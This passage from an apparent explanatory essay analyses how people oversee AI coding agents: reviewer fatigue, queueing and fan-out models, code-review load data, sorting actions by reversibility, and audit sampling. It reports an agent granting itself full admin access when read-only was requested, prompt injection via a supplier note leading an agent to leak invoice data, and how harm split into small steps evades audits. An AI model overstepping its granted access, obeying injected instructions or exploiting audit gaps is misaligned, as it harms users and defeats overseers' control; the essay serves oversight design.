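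The 125 actions are also unlike an agent's ordinary work, because Turan chose them to be hard. One person labelled them for the paper and judged 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The software is poor at telling these from the safe ones, so even the best policy lets so many through. Most of a real agent's requests are harmless, many of them obviously so, which would probably put the safest share far below 64%.

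The model is more useful for estimating how much one extra request weakens review of later ones. At the 45th request, the reviewer's reliability is 60%. Leaving that request out would move the next 20 forward by one place and raise the reviewer's reliability on each by two points, or 40 points in total. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if this action's chance of being dangerous is more than two thirds (40/60) of the average chance among the next 20. If one in a hundred of those is dangerous, the threshold is about 0.7%. Sending an action with a 0.1% risk for review would then do more harm than leaving it unchecked, even ignoring the reviewer's time.

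### Rotation, friction and practice

The reviewer Turan describes gets tired but keeps their skills. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also erodes the skills that oversight requires. People who hand work to agents look for evidence and question plans less often, so they rely more on cues such as a fluent explanation.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If vendors train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to produce what tired people accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is a plausible extension of known problems with training on human ratings, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened to a deployed agent.

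Four of their remedies are aimed directly at fatigue and skill loss, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first is rotation, in which people move between different tasks, or do the same task with and without AI. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested something close to this in a flight simulator. Participants had to notice when an automatic engine monitor failed, and at first they did this poorly. After ten minutes of doing the monitoring themselves, they caught more of its later failures. This is encouraging, though the study covered one simulated task and not months of work.

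The evidence for enforced breaks is more mixed. In laboratory experiments, breaks usually reduce the decline in performance. But the English mammogram readers raised more false alarms after a break without finding additional cancers, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose when to stop.

Deliberate friction makes reviewers think before they can approve. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, having people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance, but they liked the system less. A developer who dislikes a prompt can often turn it off, so asking for a written reason before every test run would probably lead more users to turn on auto-approve. Friction therefore makes most sense for a few consequential actions.

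Regular practice without AI has the clearest rationale but perhaps the weakest evidence. The colonoscopy study gives reason to worry that skills fade, but it didn't test whether practice preserves them or how much practice would be enough. The deployer also loses the time the agent would have saved on those tasks, which is easier to estimate than the benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent, so that a deployer notices when their attention slips. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know that fast approvals count against them may also just wait before clicking.

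### Asking less often

Perhaps deployers can avoid causing reviewer fatigue in the first place. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend setting limits within which an agent may act freely, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch. But they doubt better tools are enough, because people still tire in long sessions and may lack the expertise to judge what the tools show them.

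Zhong and colleagues built a system along these lines, called YoloFS. It holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking and the user can review the actual changes at the end. It prompts the user during the work only for access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it (99%) and needed fewer responses from the user. In another 11 tasks, where a command had hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 and left it for the user's final review in the other 3.

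This shows that a deployer can remove many requests without making the agent less useful. It doesn't show that a user would notice the damage in those last three tasks. Staging also works only for files, since it can't hold back a payment that a bank has already processed.

Choosing well which requests a person reviews should make each one easier to judge, because it reduces false warnings and makes real dangers less rare. Suppose 1,000 requests include 5 dangerous ones, and a deployer sends only the riskiest 100 to a person, which include 4 of the 5. The dangerous share rises from 0.5% to 4%, but one dangerous action goes through unseen. The reviewer still stops more dangerous actions than they would by reviewing all 1,000 requests if their catch rate rises by more than a quarter, for example from 13.6% to just over 17%. An increase of that size seems achievable because rarity strongly affects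 people's catch rates in the laboratory, though no one appears to have measured it for agents.

Fewer review requests won't prevent skill loss and could speed it up. A developer who sees only the riskiest tenth of an agent's actions has less chance to learn what normal work on that system looks like, and may find it harder to spot problems. A deployer that cuts requests this far so has more reason to keep its developers doing some of the work by hand.

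## How many agents can one person oversee?

When a deployer sends fewer requests for review, each reviewer could use the freed time to oversee more agents. Robotics researchers have long studied how many robots one person can oversee, because operators often have to run several at once.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can run at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which is about military robot swarms, credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003) and defines it using two times. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on the robot.

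fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a developer's attention. While it runs, the developer can spend 4 minutes on each of five other agents, so the fan-out is 6. (The "+ 1" is the agent the developer is currently dealing with. The earlier limit of 7 agents for a developer who approves every action left it out, and this formula would give 8.)

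Measured values vary a lot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task, returns diminished beyond about 8 robots. In a search-and-rescue scenario in *Plan or not* (2014), the fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate at once) was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. At a fan-out of 1.66, one robot takes up 60% of the operator's time.

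At the other extreme, the robots in *Reverse to Advance* (2026) practised handling objects for 17 to 41 minutes and needed less than a minute of help. At that rate, ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 31% of the time. This estimate is extrapolated from one robot, and the paper warns that such averages don't limit how many robots call for help at the same time.

For AI agents, neglect time is easy to overestimate because an agent can keep doing the wrong thing without asking for help. If it misunderstands the task in the second minute, its neglect time is about two minutes, even if it works for another hour. A longer run also leaves more to check. An agent that runs for 40 minutes and then needs 8 minutes of review has the same fan-out as one that runs for 20 and needs 4.

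Interaction time is easy to underestimate because a developer who has just dealt with five other agents must first remember what this one was doing. If remembering takes 2 minutes, interaction time rises from 4 minutes to 6 and fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3.

A person who watches agents without waiting for requests also has to notice which one needs help. Swamy, Reddy and Levine point out in *Scaled Autonomy* (2019) that people get worse at this as the number of robots grows. Their software learns from an operator's choices among a few robots, then picks the one the operator would probably choose from a larger group. It helped in a simulated navigation task with twelve participants, but nobody seems to have tried it on coding agents.

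### Requests that arrive together

The fan-out formula assumes that each agent needs attention just as the developer finishes with the previous one. In practice, three agents may stop within a minute and then none for 15 minutes.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average, s. If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, a new request finds an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) requests ahead of it, including the one under review. Each takes s minutes on average, so

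mean wait = s × ρ/(1 − ρ)

With reviews that average 5 minutes, this gives:

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Requests ahead of a new one | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes |

A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time gets through only 19% more work than one who is busy 80% of the time, but requests wait almost five times as long. The waits would halve if every review took exactly 5 minutes. They would be longer if requests came in bunches, for example when a shared test server failed and every agent stopped at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists among the ways such systems fail that oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene.

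Reviewers close to full load can make the queue much shorter by being slightly less careful. At 95% load, cutting the average review from 5 minutes to 4 reduces the load to 76% and the wait from 95 minutes to 13. Skipping one review in five has nearly the same effect, with a wait of 16 minutes. The shorter wait is obvious immediately, while the extra errors turn up later or not at all. A deployer that plans for its reviewers to be busy all day should therefore expect them to skim or skip some reviews, even before they get tired.

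This model suits a reviewer who receives requests from a whole company. With one developer and a few agents, the queue can't grow without limit, because an agent that is waiting sends no more requests. The cost is idle agents instead. For agents that run for 20 minutes and need 4, with both times varying at random, the same kind of calculation gives:

| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Mean wait | Agents working at any moment |
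|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |
| 12 | 99.7% | 24.2 minutes | 5.0 |

If six agents needed help at evenly spaced times, five could keep working while the developer dealt with the sixth. When the timing is random, an average of only four are working. Doubling the number of agents to twelve raises that average to about five and leaves the developer almost no free time. The average can't exceed five, because a developer who needs 4 minutes per agent can restart only five in 20 minutes.

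### A ceiling on the speed-up

Handing a task to an agent also leaves some work that adding agents doesn't remove. Somebody has to describe the task, wait for the result and check it, so

speed-up = time without the agent/(time specifying + time waiting + time checking)

Suppose a task takes a developer four hours. Describing it to an agent takes 15 minutes, the agent runs for 20, and checking the result takes 25, so the task is done in one hour, four times as fast. If the agent finished instantly, the task would be done six times as fast. Any further speed-up would require less explanation or less checking.

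If the finished work waits 95 minutes for an overloaded reviewer, the task takes 155 minutes and the speed-up falls to about 1.5. But people still spend only 40 minutes on it, so if they work on other tasks while they wait, they can complete six times as many as before. A company that counts completed tasks per developer will therefore see a much larger gain than a customer waiting for one repair.

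### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

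The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. It's hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when and how much to use it, but the paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5.

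The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. AI took over much of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
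| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. With 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests, the share that received comments would fall from 39% to about 19% if each reviewer commented on the same number as before. It fell to 21%, which suggests that each reviewer could do a fairly fixed amount of careful review and that little of it went to the extra pull requests.

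The queue for careful review also got slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered, but mainly because more of them bypassed that queue.

Human review has become more common for at least some AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. However, in 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent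 review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

### What reverts can and cannot show

After the company handed so much review to AI, the share of its pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. If the new arrangement had let through a lot of code that visibly broke the product, developers would have had to undo much of it. He and his colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

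The revert rate is much weaker evidence about less visible damage. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing it is easier than writing another fix. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but without the company's bug reports, nobody can tell how many repaired old defects and how many repaired new AI-written code. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request than after other work, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests busier developers more than worse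 code.

Another possibility is that the lost reviews had been catching few errors. Half of all pull requests received only silent approval both before and after the change, and the study has no catch rate for any kind of review. Planting test errors before and after the change would have been far more informative than counting reverts.

The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of what customers receive. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release can contain more changes than before, so the 30% may understate the gain, but downloads didn't rise to match the extra activity. The speed-up formula would predict this gap if writing code got much faster and the later steps didn't, though slow review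 is only one possible cause.

### Should people review code at all?

Some companies want to remove the bottleneck by ending human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a free operating system, require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a person to be responsible.

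The two sides disagree about whether tests and AI reviewers can catch what a person would, and about whether people still need to understand the code. Better bug-finding software could settle the first disagreement, but it wouldn't give a team the understanding its developers used to get from reading each other's work.

Newman and colleagues don't test either position. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others about how reviewing had changed since AI began writing code. These are some of the answers, with neutral ones left out:

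| Since AI-assisted coding | More often, or harder | Less often, or easier |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with the volume is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| The author can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer feels pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |

Most reviewers seem to be settling between the two extremes. In the survey, 71% said they now focus more on higher-level concerns such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI had already dealt with the small errors, while others no longer had time to read every line.

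AI review has not solved the growing volume of reviews. Among people who used it, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. Yet they found it slightly harder to keep up with reviews than people who didn't use it, probably because reviewers with too much work are more likely to turn to AI. Saving a few minutes per review also doesn't help much if the number of reviews doubles.

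When respondents were asked which two changes to the process had helped most, 27% chose having authors check their own work before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours, although fewer respondents had seen that tried. A check by the author saves the reviewer time and may also prevent a second round of review, which shortens the queue because a pull request sent back twice has to be reviewed three times.

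These are opinions from one company, where 9% of the people invited responded. None of the remedies has a measured effect on errors. The answers describe the strain on reviewers much better than its consequences.

### The cheapest team in a simulation

Herbold simulated teams of developers and agents under 432 combinations of developer skill, agent quality, workload and the cost of bugs. For each combination, a search program looked for the numbers of developers and agents that gave the lowest cost per feature, counting salaries, AI fees and the damage from bugs that reached customers.

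Herbold assumes each agent needs 2.5 hours of supervision a week, so 16 agents fill a developer's 40-hour week. Good documentation makes supervision quicker and can raise the limit to between 24 and 27. At any of these limits, the developer has no time left to approve designs, help a stuck agent or fix a bug.

The cheapest teams didn't try to give each developer as many agents as possible. In 65% of the scenarios, they spent more on developers than on agents, and the median team spent 32 cents on agents for every dollar on developers. On average, 61% of agent spending went to finding bugs and 28% to writing features. When the agents were good, developers spent nearly 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. The best schedule was usually a release every four weeks, with no new features in the last two.

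Agent quality mattered most to whether agents were worth having. Excluding workloads that no human-only team could handle, teams with the best agents were cheaper than human-only teams in 99% of scenarios. With the weakest agents at ordinary prices, the figure fell to 56%. Weak agents were an even worse choice when bugs were expensive, because the money saved on writing code went to damage and repairs.

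Some of the assumptions favour agents. Herbold takes their error rates from benchmark scores, which he considers optimistic. He also assumes that an AI reviewer that missed a bug once has the same chance of finding it next time. But a reviewer that misunderstands the code will probably misunderstand it again, so repeated AI review is likely to be less effective than this assumption implies.

The model's bigger weakness as a guide to human review is that supervision uses up the developer's hours but doesn't catch any bugs, because only tests and AI reviewers find them. The simulation therefore can't show what a company would lose if its developers supervised less. The limit on agents per developer also depends directly on the assumed supervision time. If supervising an agent takes an hour a day, one developer can handle at most 8.

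## Which actions should wait for a person?

A developer who supervises eight agents can't approve everything they do, so some actions have to go ahead without review. The deployer needs to choose these actions so that uncaught mistakes do little harm.

### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

Suppose the agent that fixed the online shop's discount bug also tries to repair the damage the bug did. The table lists the answers to four questions about five of the agent's actions.

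| Action | Can anyone undo it? | How far could damage spread? | Who would bear it? | Did the developer ask for it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Nothing to undo | Test environment | Nobody | In effect, yes | Go ahead |
| Edit the code on a separate branch | Yes, from the version history | One branch | The developer | Yes | Go ahead, review before the merge |
| Deploy the fix | The code yes, sales made meanwhile no | Every customer | The shop and its customers | Yes | Wait |
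| Correct the totals of 212 past orders | Yes, if somebody saved the old totals | 212 customers and the accounts | Mostly the customers | No | Wait |
| Email those customers | No | 212 people | The shop and its customers | No | Wait |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among five criteria for deciding which actions should wait for a person, because it "converts an error into a cost". This slightly overstates the benefit of reversibility, since correcting a wrong price doesn't help the people who have already paid it.

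*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action fully restorable: somebody has saved the earlier state in full, the agent's user can restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. An email fails the third condition even if the sender deletes it a second later.

One suggested policy sorts an agent's actions into five levels. The agent may freely take actions that change nothing, and may take actions whose effects can be undone if it reports them afterwards. If a further step can make up for an action at a known cost, as a refund makes up for a wrong charge, the agent asks first or stays within an agreed budget. It asks every time before taking an action that is hard to reverse, and never takes an irreversible one on its own.

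An action that looks trivial may still need a person's approval if it could have wide effects. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking but need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory. Changing one line in an agent's own settings would be easy to undo, but it could remove the approval requirement for all later actions.

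The third question matters because a deployer that counts only its own losses will review too few actions. Actions that could hurt outsiders should therefore wait for review more often than those losses alone would justify.

Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions on two scales, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A developer who types "delete the staging database" gains little from a prompt asking whether to delete it. But people rarely spell out everything an agent ends up doing. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. A gap like this between the request and the action is a good reason to stop, even if the action is reversible.

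Sorting actions is harder than the table makes it look. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call. When Sufi rated 148 of them again with an AI's help, the new rating matched the old one for only 75 and was more cautious for 67. Some of the differences depended on whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

Better sorting doesn't necessarily reduce the number of requests, either. Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to recorded agent runs. They counted the requests each policy would have produced in 1,209 harmless runs and the harmful actions it would have held for approval in 29 runs where an attacker had misled the agent.

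| Policy | Requests in harmless runs | Harmful actions held, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| Sort by reversibility and by what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 |

The 11 extra actions in the last row were all visits to web pages. An agent that has read private data can leak it just by opening a page, if it puts the data in the address. The runs used one older model on test tasks, so the perfect score won't carry over to real attacks. Still, the policy that required review least often also let the most attacks through. To require review less often without letting more attacks through, a deployer has to make the actions themselves less dangerous.

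### Making mistakes cheaper

If a check costs $2 and the agent is wrong 1% of the time, checking a refund saves money only when a wrong one costs more than $200, even if the reviewer catches every error. So a deployer that caps refunds at $100 can stop checking them one by one. It also needs a cap on the daily total, because an agent that misreads the refund policy could issue 500 wrong refunds in one morning. With a daily limit of $2,000, the agent stops after 20 refunds of $100, and a person can review the whole batch.

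Narrow permissions also remove the need for some checks. If the agent can only read the payments database, nobody has to check whether a query will corrupt the data, though it could still expose customer information. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, type of input or resource. High-risk operations should not qualify for standing approval, or should need fresh confirmation from time to time.

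Backups can make a destructive action reversible. The system in *Parallax* (2026) saves a copy before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. A backup can't recall an email or a published message, so *Parallax* still recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world. Backups also help only if the agent can't destroy them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the data and the recovery copies.

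Restoring a backup can erase work done since it was saved. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent changed a file, someone else edited it, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved file erased the other person's work every time. Comparing and merging the versions kept that work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but if they were on the same line, this method left the file for a person to sort out. An action is therefore easiest to undo soon after it happens. A monthly audit may find an error that the deployer could have reversed cleanly on the first day, but by then a month of other people's work depends on it.

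A staging copy lets the deployer see some of an action's effects before they are real. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that tries each countermeasure on a simulated copy of the network, which might show that the countermeasure would cut off the only working name server. The agent may take only reversible steps on its own, such as isolating an email, and it must supply a script to reverse each one. These safeguards matter most when there is no time to ask a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that when a decision must be made faster than a competent person can review it, the deployer can only choose whether to automate the action.

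### Before, during and after the work

Developers already spread their attention over the whole job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found four kinds of oversight work:

- Before giving the agent a task, they set limits, for example by listing things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions. Some simply kept the defaults.
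- They planned with the agent, split large tasks into small ones, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves.
- They occasionally watched the agent work.
- They reviewed the result, which was the kind of oversight they talked about most.

The interviewed developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. This fits poorly with Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users replace approval with monitoring. One possible reason is that these developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company. When the developers spotted a problem midway, redirecting the agent often failed. One developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

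They put effort into planning because it saved them review and repairs later. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, and it takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

That may be true, but plans also give people more to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 decisions and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single command. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%. So users could review plans and commands equally carefully and still produce both figures.

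A rejected plan isn't always a bad one. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose users can only approve a plan or send it back for revision. If Claude Code users treat the choice the same way, many of their rejections are requests for improvement. People who use plan mode have also often chosen to read a plan, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them.

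Both explanations probably contribute. The low catch rate among Anthropic's testers shows that people read commands badly, but nobody seems to have tested whether they read plans any better by planting dangerous steps in them. People are 13 times as likely to change what the agent does when asked to approve a plan as when asked to approve a command. Reviewing plans is therefore a good use of a person's time, at least for catching misunderstandings.

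An approved plan only describes what the agent intends to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the code. Developers also took three other shortcuts: they treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed.

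Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems right for a prototype, but in a production system the first shortcut is risky because an agent can depart from its plan without anyone noticing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes that the agent look for ambiguities before carrying out a plan and ask about any that matter, then review tool failures and any significant changes it made along the way before reporting back. That review relies partly on the agent recognising its own departures from the plan. A deployer can add a cruder but more independent check by comparing the files named in the plan with the files that changed.

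As Jarmak points out, a checkpoint that comes after a deployment has made a change permanent can only record what happened. A person can review the plan and the finished code at any time before the code goes live, but the decision to email 212 customers needs review before the emails go out.

### What a request should contain

A reviewer needs enough information to decide whether to approve a waiting action. Most products show a single command or call, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even an attentive reviewer may need more than that.

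*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

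They tested four ways of presenting such requests with 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
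| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth display joined the facts into a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The estimated further gain from organising them was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Even with the best display, people let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Real reviewers would see far fewer harmful requests, which tends to make people less alert.

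The browser-agent display relied on the agent's own account, and it helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident in wrong answers. This one instead took its facts from a separate record of what the agent had done. People took twice as long with it as with the short description, a difference of 17 seconds. That extra time is easy to justify for an email to 212 customers, but not for each of a thousand test runs.

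For the change to past orders, a useful request would tell the developer:

- **The effect:** the totals of 212 past orders will rise by $3,180 altogether, and no customer will receive a message.
- **The original request:** the developer asked for the discount bug to be fixed and the fix deployed, and didn't mention past orders.
- **The way back:** the old totals are in a saved copy, and restoring them takes a minute.
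- **The alternatives:** the agent could leave the orders alone or send a list to the accounts department.

The command should be available but needn't come first. In Jarmak's system, a request must also include a recommendation, explain why the system can't decide alone, and ask a question that the person can answer in one line. A recommendation saves time, but it can also steer the reviewer, as the coin-flip trial with the causal inference experts showed. For an important choice, it may be better to show the alternatives before the recommendation.

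A reviewer should be able to correct a request as well as accept or reject it. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes two kinds of human validation in Amazon's service for building agents, with the example of an assistant that books employees' time off. With "user confirmation", the employee sees the proposed booking and clicks Confirm or Reject. With "return of control", the agent hands the booking to the company's application, which shows it in an editable form. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can change the date before submitting the form.

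Return of control takes more work to build because the application has to provide the form, carry out the action and run its own checks. If the agent has confirmed that the employee has enough leave for 3 days and the employee then changes the 3 to 100, the agent's check no longer applies. Similarly, if the agent changes the details after a person has approved them, the approval shouldn't carry over.

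Reviewers sometimes don't answer an approval request, so AWS recommends a time limit after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a safe default takes effect, usually blocking the action. If silence counted as approval, the action could go ahead without anyone reviewing it.

### Auditing what nobody approved

Actions that don't wait for a person still need some checking, or the deployer won't learn that some of them should have waited. Deployers usually do this by auditing a sample. The sample has to be random because auditors who pick whatever looks suspicious can find errors but can't tell how common they are.

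A deployer may still sample risky work more heavily if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose auditors examine 100 of 1,000 refunds and find 2 errors, then examine 100 of 9,000 text edits and find 1. Combining the two samples gives 3 errors in 200 actions, a rate of 1.5%. Scaling each sample up to its group gives an estimated 20 errors among the refunds and 90 among the edits, or 1.1% of all 10,000 actions.

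The audit rate can also depend on the results. Factories have done this for decades with switching rules, such as those in the US military standard MIL-STD-105. If inspectors reject two out of five consecutive batches, they move to tightened inspection. They return to normal inspection after five accepted batches in a row, and may move to reduced inspection after ten if production is steady. In factories, tightening usually means tolerating fewer defects in a sample of the same size. For an agent, it could mean raising the audit rate from 5% to 20%.

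A deployer might audit 45 actions a day and reduce the rate after ten days without an error. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 1% chance of passing all 450 audits, while one that is wrong 0.1% of the time has a 64% chance. The rule separates the two agents well, as long as the auditors notice the errors. If they miss half of them, the worse agent's chance rises to about 10%.

Airports deal with that problem by testing the screeners. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that they were a test. A deployer can likewise plant errors in approval requests and audits. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because obvious mistakes would inflate the measured catch rate. The system must also prevent a planted action from running, even if somebody approves it.

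### A day of 1,000 actions

These methods can work together. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, and 8 of them are irreversible, which is the proportion Claude found in Anthropic's sample of tool calls. A person reviews all 8 before they happen. Another 100 are medium-risk and go to checking software, which refers 10 to a person. The remaining 892 go ahead, and auditors examine a random 5% of them afterwards.

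| Kind of action | Number | Seen by a person | Minutes each | Human time | Time if people reviewed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 8 | 8 | 5 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Medium risk | 100 | 10 | 3 | 30 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Low risk | 892 | About 45 | 1 | 45 minutes | 892 minutes |
| Total | 1,000 | About 63 | | About 115 minutes | About 1,230 minutes |

The company spends just under two hours a day on review instead of more than twenty. It spends about a third of that time on fewer than 1% of the actions.

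The software lets 90 medium-risk actions through without human review. If the company reviews only the 10 that the software refers, it can count false alarms but not misses. Jarmak recommends sampling the cases that a monitor didn't flag. Reviewing 10 of the 90 at random would add half an hour a day.

The design also depends heavily on sorting actions correctly by risk. If 1% of the actions labeled low-risk are in fact irreversible, about 9 irreversible actions a day would go ahead without prior approval, more than the 8 actions that wait for a person. The audit would find one of them roughly every two days, after it had taken effect.

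Harm built from many small steps is harder to find. Suppose an agent leaks a customer list in ten steps, each of which looks harmless. A 5% audit has a 40% chance of including at least one step, which may show nothing wrong by itself, but only a 9% chance of including two or more. Reviewers can miss the harm even when they see the history. Hossain and colleagues found that when a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the display organised around consequences.

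Auditing whole tasks would help the auditor see how the agent's steps connect. The auditor could also notice things the agent should have done but didn't, such as an order it failed to correct, which no sample of its actions would contain. If a typical task takes 40 actions, auditing one or two complete tasks a day would take about as long as auditing 45 scattered actions. The company would get a rougher estimate of the error rate, however, because actions within a task tend to go wrong together.

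## Can software do the reviewing, or decide when to ask?

The company with 1,000 actions a day sends its 100 medium-risk actions to checking software, which refers only 10 of them to a person. In the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, an automated reviewer (another AI model) can now answer nearly all the approval requests that a developer would otherwise get. An agent can also decide for itself when to ask a person, without a separate reviewer.

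### How auto mode sorts actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews the agent's actions, but many actions skip this review. Anthropic lets the agent read and search files without review because this changes nothing, and users can write rules that exempt other commands. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, since the developer can inspect and undo them through version control. The model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In the bug fix, the 22 file reads and 6 edits would skip review, and the model would review the other 12 actions.

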